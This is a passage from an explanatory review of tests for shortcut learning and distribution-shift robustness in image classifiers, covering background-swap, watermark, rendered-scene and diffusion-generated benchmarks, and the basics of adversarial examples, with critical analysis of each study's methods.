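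A later version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, adds a shortcut based on intensity. In its experiments, ViTs without positional encodings, which mark each patch's position, almost entirely ignore the objects when a shortcut is present. These models have little information about where a square is, so this result probably reflects the intensity shortcut.

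Suhail and Sethi also found that a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment during training larger, increased reliance on the white square. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found the opposite across several kinds of network and many datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and the stars and moons.

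The presence of exceptions could explain the difference. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a high learning rate makes a network confident early, while it still follows the shortcut. The network then makes confident mistakes on the exceptions, and standard training penalizes these heavily. Suppose that 5% of the training images are exceptions and that the network follows the shortcut with the same confidence $k$ on every image. The penalty is $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ for each right answer and $\ln(1+e^{k})$ for each wrong one. At $k=1$, the exceptions contribute 18% of the total penalty. At $k=5$, they contribute 98%, so they almost completely determine what the network learns next. With a low learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, much as in the margin argument.

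The white squares had no exceptions, so this mechanism could not operate there. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they do not establish which rate is better for a collection whose shortcuts and exceptions are unknown.

### Swapping the background

The second design, which alters the test images for an already trained model, can use photographs from the collection the model was trained on. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, to create ImageNet-9. They cut the objects out of the test photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

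Pasting can itself cause errors, because it leaves hard edges, mismatched light and sometimes a missing leg. Xiao and colleagues control for this by making two pasted versions of the images. In one, each object gets a background from another image of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, the background comes from a class picked at random. Both versions have pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network relies on the link between background and class. The results below are for two copies of ResNet-50.

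| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pasted onto a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Pasted onto a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The link between background and class accounts for 6.0 points of the first network's drop in accuracy and 14.3 points of the second's. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the first network lost 13.9 points even when the new background suited the class. Without that control, the two networks would seem to depend on backgrounds about equally. Across all the networks tested, the drop due to the link was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of classes nor the amount of data explained much of this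 difference.

The control has two flaws that would make the measured gap smaller. A background from the same class can still be wrong for a particular object, such as a wood behind a seabird, and one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class. Traces of the old background around the object could also affect the results, so the researchers removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

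Two of their more striking figures lack this control. They concluded that one network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images, because it classified the originals correctly but not the versions with random backgrounds. Some of those errors must come from pasting. They also found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class. Each object was tried on many backgrounds and counted if any one of them misled the network, so this figure does not show how often an unusual background would do so.

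However, backgrounds contain useful information. Networks trained on photographs with the objects removed classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone and less easily misled by backgrounds.

### Adding a watermark

Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a less obvious cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the test photographs of cartons has one, and ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes.

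Li and colleagues tested whether networks use the watermark by adding a transparent one to every ImageNet test photograph, and called the new set ImageNet-W. The added watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" in the same script and position as the original watermarks, but with different wording. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

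Most of the lost accuracy probably has causes other than the carton shortcut. A watermark also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and this can cause errors too. If the shortcut caused all the new errors, the networks would answer "carton" in nearly every one. But the average probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7. Across all models, the rise was 1.7 points.

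The photographs of actual cartons are better evidence. With the watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points, whereas a watermark that merely interfered with recognition would have lowered it. The average gain was 26.7 points. Versions of CLIP gained 12 to 16 points, and Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, the web collection used to train some of those versions. The evidence is strong for ResNet-50 but much weaker for CLIP, because ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class and a 12-point gain is six photographs.

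*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the test by using readable words, such as "church", as watermarks on photographs from ten classes. For some word-class pairs, the watermark clearly lowered the accuracy of models trained on captions, but it had no effect on DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The paper suggests that models trained with text learn to attend to words in pictures. That would be a different shortcut from the carton watermark, which worked regardless of what the characters meant.

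### Pasting an object into a detector's scene

For object detectors, the cue can be another object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector of the time sometimes missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. Its output for the rest of the room also changed. In some versions it no longer detected a cup and a book, and in another it labelled a chair a couch.

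The elephant may simply have covered other objects. In 29 photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across the whole image and compared the detector's boxes before and after. They counted a position as affected if boxes with the same label overlapped by less than half on average.

| Positions counted | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6% |
| Those where the pasted object covered at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% |
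| Those where it covered none of them | 4.5% |

Covering therefore explains most of the effect, but a pasted object can also change what a detector finds elsewhere in the picture. One likely reason is that the features a detector uses to label a box also depend on pixels around the object. When a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra, blanking everything outside the box did not help. Also blanking the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat corrected the label to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog". Another possible reason is that detectors discard a candidate box if it overlaps one with a higher score. Hiding one object can therefore bring back a discarded box, which may cause further changes.

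Elephants rarely appear in living rooms, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph. The models made similar errors, such as labelling the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. Unusual pairings therefore cannot be the only cause. But the copies still have hard edges, which the researchers acknowledge may be unlike anything in the training images. Pasting in a meaningless shape with the same outline would help to show how much the edges matter.

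### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

All of these tests change one cue at a time, but a photograph may contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues planted two in UrbanCars, where each image shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear on country roads and beside animals such as cows at the same rates. The background and object are chosen independently for each type of car, so both match the car in 90.25% of training images and neither does in 0.25%.

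The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of images and how far it drops when one or both cues are unusual. Group DRO, the method described for Waterbirds, is used here with labels for the background, the object or both.

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
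| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

A network with standard training stays fairly accurate when one cue is unusual, because the other still supports the right answer, but its accuracy is only 28.4% when both are unusual. This drop is far larger than the two separate drops added together, but it can occur without any special interaction between the cues. If each unusual cue lowered accuracy by a fixed amount on the logit scale, the separate drops would predict an accuracy of about 19% when both are unusual. Testing shortcuts one at a time can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

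Group DRO with background labels reduces the accuracy drop for an unusual background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop for an unusual object grows from 11.2 to 26.9. Training has made the background less useful, while the object still predicts the class correctly 95% of the time, so the network relies on the object more. Using object labels instead reduces the drop for unusual objects and increases it for unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

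Some methods try to infer the shortcut instead of using labels. One of them, JTT, trains a network briefly and treats its mistakes as likely exceptions to a shortcut. On UrbanCars, a network relies mostly on the background after one pass through the training images, but about equally on the background and the object after two. Which shortcut became stronger depended on whether JTT inferred the exceptions after one pass or two. With one pass, the drop for an unusual background shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for an unusual object grew to 13.3. With two, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

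The trade-off is real but less severe than its name suggests. Even with labels for only one cue, group DRO did better than standard training when both cues were unusual. Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, slightly reduced both shortcuts. Li and colleagues' method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Using it requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance, but not which images contain them.

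The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Giving the training images new artistic styles reduced ResNet-50's reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 points to 36. That increase amounts to three of the 50 carton photographs. Many of the other increases are only a few per cent of the original gap. A ViT pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images showed a larger one. When Li and colleagues retrained only its last layer on ImageNet, its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. When they retrained the whole network, the gap was 4.4.

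### Cues that nobody planted

A controlled change can show that a cue affects a model's answers, but researchers have to think of the cue first. Li and colleagues presented the carton watermark as a new discovery, even though it was in one of the most heavily studied image collections in the field. Images with planted cues may also contain others that researchers haven't thought of. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all indicated the same class. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so they had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

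## Tests built from rendered scenes and generated images

Rendering avoids the hard edges and mismatched light of pasted photographs. A 3D engine, the kind of software used to make video games and animated films, stores a scene as separate properties, such as the object's shape, surface and rotation, the camera position, the lighting and the surroundings. It calculates the picture from these properties. If someone replaces the meadow around a cow with a beach, the engine recalculates the shadows and reflections on the cow.

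A generative model creates images from text prompts rather than 3D models. It can generate images of far more things than anyone has modelled in 3D, but changing the background in a prompt for a picture of a cow may also change the cow.

### Changing one property of a rendered scene

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a testing system that uses the graphics program Blender. The user supplies 3D objects and surroundings and chooses which properties to vary. The software then renders the combinations and records a model's answers. They used it to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with objects from 16 ImageNet classes.

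They placed a coffee mug in 408 different surroundings. The network recognized it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and among buildings, although it should have done best indoors if it treated a mug's usual surroundings as a cue. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter explains the pattern better than missing context does. A change of background can therefore cause errors even when the network isn't using the background as a shortcut. Some errors did look like shortcuts, though. The network often labelled the pond scene "birdhouse" and the sidewalk scene "traffic light", although neither object was there.

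The network also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and suspected that the network relied on it. They tested this by filling the mug with various mixtures of coffee, milk and water and changing nothing else. The network's prediction stayed the same across all the mixtures from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and other mixtures made labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle" more likely.

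These images are very close to counterfactual pairs, and they clearly show that the liquid affected the network's answers. They are weaker evidence about how the network recognizes mugs in general. It recognized the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time on a plain white background, so its answers may have been easy to change.

Properties such as size and background can also interact. The network usually recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but failed to do so in one sunlit mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

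*PUG* includes an animal set with every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Its ImageNet set has more properties but varies only one at a time, which limits it to 88,328 images of 151 classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then accuracy on the rendered images, averaged over all settings of each property.

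| Model | Photographs | Background varied | Size varied | Texture varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 29.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 13.6% |
| Swin transformer | 83.6% | 42.0% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 30.9% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 4.3% |

The rendered look may account for much of the 52-point drop from 81.5 to 29.5, since accuracy was low whichever property varied. A fair measure of the background's effect compares accuracy on one rendered background with accuracy on another. The scores for light also need a human comparison, because the objects may be hard to see at some of the seven intensities.

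A ResNet-50 trained on the animal set with 50 of the backgrounds recognized 80% of the animals on the other 14. When the training images showed a few of the animals on every background, the model became worse at recognizing the other animals on backgrounds where it had not seen them. Such training probably creates a shortcut, because if only ten animals appear in the museum during training, the museum becomes a cue for those ten.

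A third set makes its questions harder in steps, which helps separate some capability failures from others. A model first has to name the scene, then an animal in it, then the animal's position, and then two animals at once. If it can't recognize a camel, its errors about which side the camel is on are weak evidence about whether it can tell left from right. Ten models that match images with captions, including several versions of CLIP, chose between a correct caption and one with left and right swapped. For single animals they scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current VLMs.

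For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) tested newer image encoders in this way, using Unreal Engine 5 to vary viewpoint, material, light, background and fog. Accuracy fell sharply from photographs to rendered images, most of all for standard classifiers such as ResNet-50. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels, lost much less accuracy but still had trouble with objects seen from above. Leinberger also reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet made encoders more responsive to structures in the background. Part of the evidence is heat maps, which show only approximately which image regions influenced an answer.

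### Designed experiments

The number of scenes needed to test every combination of settings grows quickly. Five properties with two settings each need 32 scenes, and ten need 1,024. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) proposes using a fractional factorial design, a method from agricultural and industrial research that tests a balanced selection of the combinations.

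The eight scenes below vary five properties, using the cows and horses from the earlier example. Each setting appears in four scenes, and any two settings of different properties appear together in two. The last column shows how a model does if it answers "cow" for grass and "horse" for sand.

| Animal | Ground | Light | Camera | Size | Ground-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | Bright | Low | Large | Right |
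| Cow | Grass | Dim | Low | Small | Right |
| Cow | Sand | Bright | High | Large | Wrong |
| Cow | Sand | Dim | High | Small | Wrong |
| Horse | Grass | Bright | High | Small | Wrong |
| Horse | Grass | Dim | High | Large | Wrong |
| Horse | Sand | Bright | Low | Small | Right |
| Horse | Sand | Dim | Low | Large | Right |

To find out which properties matter, Sarkar computes the model's loss on each image, a number that is larger for worse answers. An analysis of variance then gives an $F$ statistic for each property $j$:

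$$F_j = \frac{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{between}}(j)}{\mathrm{MS}_{\text{within}}(j)}$$

The numerator measures how much the average loss differs between the settings of the property, and the denominator measures how much the loss varies among images with the same setting. Suppose the losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three images in bright light and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three in dim light. The overall average is 0.5, so the numerator is $3(0.3)^2 + 3(0.3)^2 = 0.54$. The squared deviations within the two groups add up to 0.04. Dividing by four degrees of freedom gives a denominator of 0.01, so $F$ is 54. If light made no difference, $F$ would be around 1.

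The table shows that this method can completely miss a shortcut. The ground-only model uses nothing but the ground, yet it gets half the grass scenes and half the sand scenes right, so its average loss is the same on both and $F$ for the ground is zero. Its errors depend on the combination of animal and ground, which statisticians call an interaction, and analyzing one property at a time doesn't detect this. Sarkar acknowledges that the method covers only separate effects and may need extending where interactions matter, but a shortcut normally shows up as an interaction.

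The eight-scene design adds a second problem. The camera is low in exactly the scenes where the animal is on its usual ground, so an effect of the usual ground would look like an effect of camera height. Sarkar says eight scenes are enough to separate the individual effects of five properties from their interactions, but that takes 16. The paper's own experiments avoid this second problem because they used balanced samples of 5,000 and 400 images instead of a small design, so they did not test the promised savings.

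In the first experiment, a network learned to name three simple shapes. Sarkar planted a shortcut by making horizontal position indicate the shape in every training image, and also left out most orientations. The network scored 49.9% on balanced test images, where guessing would give 33%. The analysis found both faults, but position had an $F$ of only 2.1, compared with 45.9 for orientation and 5.8 for size, which Sarkar had not linked to shape. The analysis probably detected position only because errors were more common at some positions than at others. By the paper's stated rule, size should have counted as a shortcut too, but the results do not label it as one.

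Sarkar then retrained the network with 3,000 extra images aimed at the two faults. Some showed the missing orientations, and others came in pairs that differed only in horizontal position.

| Extra training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted, with a penalty for treating the two images of a pair differently | 75.1% |
| Targeted, without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Drawn at random from the balanced set | 82.4% |
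| Drawn by domain randomization, which varies the irrelevant properties widely | 85.1% |

The diagnosis led to a large improvement, but random balanced images worked better. Sarkar treats the last two rows as ideal references because they draw on the full balanced set. However, anyone who controls every property of a generator can produce such a set without a diagnosis. Targeting might be useful when there are too many properties to cover evenly, but these experiments do not test that.

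The second experiment used small computer-drawn scenes of three objects, and the network had to label every pixel. The penalty had a side effect that Sarkar calls sensitivity transfer. $F$ fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity, but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light brightness. Sarkar suggests that a network prevented from using some irrelevant properties relies more on others, much as reducing one shortcut strengthened another in UrbanCars.

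A simpler possible explanation is that $F$ is a ratio and the network had almost no error left by then, with an overlap score of 0.998 out of 1. A tiny difference in loss between camera angles can then produce a huge $F$. Comparing the losses directly would show whether the network had really become more sensitive. The scenes were also too easy to reveal differences between the methods, since random balanced data gave a perfect score. The background never varied in training, so it could not have been a cue there. The high initial $F$ for background is therefore better evidence of trouble with unfamiliar backgrounds than of a shortcut.

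### How diffusion models make test images

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided at each step by a written prompt. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A typical prompt was for a backpack in a wheat field.

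A version of CLIP recognized about 94% to 96% of the objects in these images, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet's photographs. The score is probably higher because the generator tends to produce typical, clearly visible examples, since unusual surroundings are unlikely to have made the objects easier to recognize. Stable Diffusion 2 also processes its prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family, so the two models may associate the word "backpack" with similar visual features.

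To make the test hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong, then had people remove the invalid ones, which left 4,835 images. A ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on them, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, scored 72.0%, but it only had to choose between the right label and the wrong label CLIP had ranked highest, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

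Selection by failure affects these scores as it does those for ImageNet-A, but here Zhang and colleagues provide a useful comparison by applying the same kind of selection to ImageNet's own photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the selecting models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

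For all three models, the selected photographs were even harder than the selected generated images. Selection alone can therefore produce a drop this large, so the ImageNet-D scores do not measure how much odd backgrounds or materials lower accuracy. The right way to measure that is to compare accuracy on the unselected images with accuracy on the same objects in ordinary settings.

The failures are still a good source of hypotheses. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". Both labels fit the setting, and moving the same bench to a lawn would test whether the pool caused the first error.

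Zhang and colleagues also found that training methods that helped on ImageNet-C did not help on ImageNet-D. One method cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 81.7% to 70.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. However, all the networks compared were ResNet-50s, and the ImageNet-D images had been selected partly with a ResNet-50.

### Why the strength of a shift can reorder models

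A request to Stable Diffusion either mentions snow or leaves it out. *CNS-Bench* makes the amount of snow adjustable. For each class and each shift, its makers trained a small set of extra weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, to capture the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". They add these to the generator's own weights $\theta$ at a chosen strength $s$:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

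With the same starting noise, raising $s$ adds snow to roughly the same picture. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the steps, which preserves the layout. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: eight artistic styles and six kinds of bad weather or dusty air, each at five strengths. It contains 192,168 images, including the unshifted versions.

Suppose model A scores 90% in light snow and 60% in heavy snow, while model B scores 86% and 75%. Which model ranks first depends on how heavy the snow in the test is. An average favours B and hides that A is better on most winter days. *CNS-Bench* found such changes in ranking with real models. When images were shifted towards a painted style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low strength but more at high strength. For the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength.

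The benchmark also records each model's failure point, the lowest strength at which it gets a given picture wrong. Failures built up gradually with snow but came suddenly with the cartoon style, at a strength of about 1.5. One explanation the paper offers is that "comic book" is an ImageNet class. If so, some of the answers counted as wrong are reasonable descriptions of the picture, and the sudden rise in failures comes partly from the labels.

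The overall results suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture. A standard vision transformer had a relative corruption error of 0.926 (lower is better), and one with a newer training recipe had 0.610. VMamba, the best design in the comparison, had 0.574. The study concludes that designs like VMamba are more robust than transformers, but VMamba's lead over the transformer with the newer recipe is much smaller than the gap between the two transformers.

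*CNS-Bench* also adds to the dispute over generative classifiers. On a sample with snow and cartoon shifts, a diffusion classifier lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy, while a discriminative transformer lost 7 and another that had first learned to fill in missing parts of images lost 5. The sample covers only two shifts, but the result is further evidence against the idea that generative training protects models from shifts in general.

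### Checking that the images show what they should

A generator may change more than the property under test. In a third experiment, Sarkar built a drawing program whose style setting also changed the object's size, making it 30% larger in one style and 21% smaller in another. Compared with a version in which style didn't affect size, $F$ rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. This shows that such a side effect distorts the results, but the method needs a version without it for comparison, and nobody has one for Stable Diffusion. A more practical check is to measure the other properties directly, for example by outlining the object in every picture and comparing its area across styles.

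Some leaks are hard to measure this way. A generator trained on captioned web images may associate snow with certain dog breeds or certain lighting. *CNS-Bench* acknowledges that it cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift.

Generators also leave faint patterns in the pixels. The usual control is to compare shifted generated images with unshifted ones from the same generator, so that both contain the patterns. A ResNet-50 scored 68% on unshifted images from plain Stable Diffusion requests. *CNS-Bench* tuned the generator to resemble ImageNet more closely and measured further drops from unshifted images made this way, on which the ResNet-50 scored 74%. This control removes the effect of any pattern that all the images share, but not of one that gets stronger as $s$ rises.

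Some generated images don't show the requested object. *CNS-Bench* compares each image twice with text and twice with the unshifted image, and automatically removes it if at least two of the four comparisons flag it. On hand-labelled examples, this filter caught 88% of the bad images and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's match between image and text caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. The additional good images it removed were mostly hard ones, so the CLIP filter made classifiers look more robust than they were.

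Mislabeled images are a much bigger problem when the tester keeps only the images that models get wrong. Suppose 1% of the generated images don't show the requested object, and the models used for selection all fail on 3% of the images, including every mislabeled one. A third of the selected images then have the wrong label, so a set like ImageNet-D needs human checks. Its 679 online workers reached 91% agreement, but the instructions let them accept an object that could be used as a member of the intended category, which implies that they knew the intended answer. People who expect a ladle will find one more easily. In a blind check, workers would choose the object's name from a list of classes without knowing the request, and the tester would keep only the images they named correctly.

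Generated difficulty labels need checking too. For *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write prompts for easy, medium and hard images of 100 classes, and used DALL-E 3 to generate 36,000 images from them. They grouped the images into triplets of one easy, one medium and one hard image. In about 80% to 90% of triplets, a classifier that got a harder image right also got the easier ones right. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of human-like, structured learning. But a classifier that is right on 90% of easy images, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones would show the same pattern in 80% of triplets even if its answers within a triplet were unrelated. The result mainly supports the difficulty labels, since models tended to make more errors on the images that were meant to be harder.

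### Whether real and synthetic versions agree

The best way to test whether a network's failure on a rendered image would also occur in a photograph is to build the scene and photograph it. Leclerc and colleagues had an accurate 3D model of a studio room. For each household object they tested, they picked five rendered scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They then placed the real object in the real room, using a phone app to match its position, and photographed it.

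The network either succeeded on both the photograph and the rendered scene or failed on both in 85% of cases. Because half the chosen scenes were failures, agreement would be 50% if the two results were unrelated. This is strong evidence that results on the renderings predict results on photographs, at least for one network in one room. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to copy.

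Most other comparisons of photographs and rendered images do not match the scenes. *What's in Common?* introduces Common-O, in which a VLM sees two pictures and picks out the objects that appear in both. About 45% of its roughly 10,500 pairs are photographs, and the rest are rendered in Unreal Engine. The best models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, scored 35% overall, and the rendered pairs were generally harder. The gap between photographs and renders was smaller for weaker models, but several of them scored below 5% overall, which leaves little room for a gap.

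The paper suggests several reasons for the difference. Models may have been trained on few images with this rendered look. The software also resized the objects to keep them apart, so a rubber duck could be as big as a remote control, and put them on unusual surfaces such as green marble. Models may also have been trained on the photographs in many older tests, a problem that new rendered images avoid. Prior exposure can explain little of the gap within Common-O, however, because four of the researchers took all its photographs specially for the test.

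The rendered look and the odd sizes are both plausible causes of the gap, and the results can't separate them. Re-rendering the same scenes with every object at its true size would show how much the sizes matter. The two halves of the test also contain different objects, which may account for some of the gap.

Across studies, synthetic images are not consistently harder than photographs.

| Synthetic images | Photographs compared | Which were harder | Same scenes? |
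|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered studio scenes | Photographs of the rebuilt scenes | Success or failure agreed in 85% of cases | Yes |
| Rendered pairs in Common-O | New photographs of other objects | Rendered, for most models | No |
| Rendered ImageNet objects | ImageNet's test photographs | Rendered, by a wide margin | No |
| ImageNet-D images before selection | ImageNet's test photographs | Photographs | No |
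| Generated snow, rain and fog | Photographs of objects in bad weather | Photographs | No |

The last row comes from *CNS-Bench*, which trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of ten kinds of object. The network's accuracy stayed at about 95% on generated images of bad weather up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, but it was lower on real bad-weather photographs than on any of the generated images. *CNS-Bench* suggests that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. These differences make the photographs a poor measure of the effect of snow, but perhaps a better guide to how the network would do outdoors.

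Scores on synthetic images therefore predict scores on photographs poorly, although they may still rank models correctly. Leinberger reports that models' rankings on the thesis's rendered images correlated strongly with their rankings on other shifted test sets, and less strongly with their rankings on sets close to ordinary ImageNet. Generally better models tend to rank higher on every test, as with synthetic distortions, but the weaker correlation with ordinary sets suggests that general quality doesn't fully explain the result.

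### Models trained on synthetic images

If generated images lack something that photographs contain, the effect should be visible in a model trained only on generated images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared several such models with models trained on photographs. The table covers three pairs, with the photograph-trained model first in each cell. Context is the accuracy kept when two features of the setting, such as place and weather, are uncommon for the object. Damage is the accuracy kept under noise, blur and similar distortions. The background gap comes from the ImageNet-9 test with pasted backgrounds.

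| Measure | ViT-B, photographs / generated | DINOv2 / SynCLR | CLIP / SynCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.8% / 51.0% | 84.5% / 80.5% | 68.3% / 55.1% |
| Context | 49.7% / 50.3% | 54.5% / 58.4% | 63.1% / 54.4% |
| Damage | 69.7% / 49.8% | 83.9% / 62.0% | 66.8% / 42.6% |
| Background gap, in points | 7.9 / 5.4 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 5.9 / 5.3 |

The clearest difference was on corrupted images, where every model trained on generated images did much worse than the models trained on photographs. Singh and colleagues point out that photograph collections already include noisy and blurred pictures, while generated images are clean. The models trained on generated images were also easier to fool with adversarial changes.

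SynCLIP and CLIP relied on backgrounds about equally. SynCLIP had a smaller gap, but it was also less accurate to begin with. As a share of accuracy on same-class backgrounds, its loss was 7.5%, compared with 7.1% for CLIP. The paired models also differ in more than the source of their images. For example, one ViT-B was trained on 1.2 million photographs, and its counterpart on 16 million generated images.

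In a better-controlled comparison, each CLIP model was trained on 371 million images, and only the source of the images differed. Models trained on photographs alone and on a mixture of photographs and generated images both reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 52% of their accuracy when images were distorted. Models trained on generated images alone reached 55% and kept 31%.

These results come from image generators available by 2023, and better ones may have narrowed the gap since. Sarkar describes the standard practice in 2026 as generating many training images, sometimes filtering them, and adding them to real ones. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that extra training on generated images that were easy for other models to classify raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ObjectNet from 21.5% to 26.1%. Extra training on ImageNet photographs raised it to only 24.8%, but helped more on ImageNet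 itself.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) improved a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-R by more than 10% by training it on the benchmark's generated images. Eight of the benchmark's 14 shifts are modelled on the styles in ImageNet-R, so the network may have become familiar with cartoons and sketches without learning a better way to recognize objects.

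## Tests that search for images a model gets wrong

An adversarial test starts from an image that a model gets right and searches for a change that makes the model get it wrong. The changed image is called an adversarial example. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model got wrong, but they are existing, unaltered photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes adversarial tests by their goal, the changes they permit and what the searcher knows about the model.

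The most studied version permits small changes to pixels. Let $x$ be an image with the right label $y$, and let $L$ be the loss of the model $f$. The search tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\delta$ lists the change to every pixel value. The condition, called an $\ell_\infty$ limit, means that no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each colour value can move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An $\ell_2$ limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the search can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

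Suppose a classifier sees two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and computes the score $2x_1 - 3x_2$. It answers "cow" if the score is positive and "horse" if it is negative. A cow image with the values (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.3. If each value can change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the most harmful change lowers the first pixel to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.4. The score becomes −0.2, and the answer becomes "horse". *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the general rule for linear classifiers, which is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction set by the sign of its weight.

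Here that rule shifts the score by $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the weights were equally large, the most harmful change would shift the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size per pixel, because random changes mostly cancel out. A change too faint to notice can therefore alter an answer when random noise of the same strength does not.

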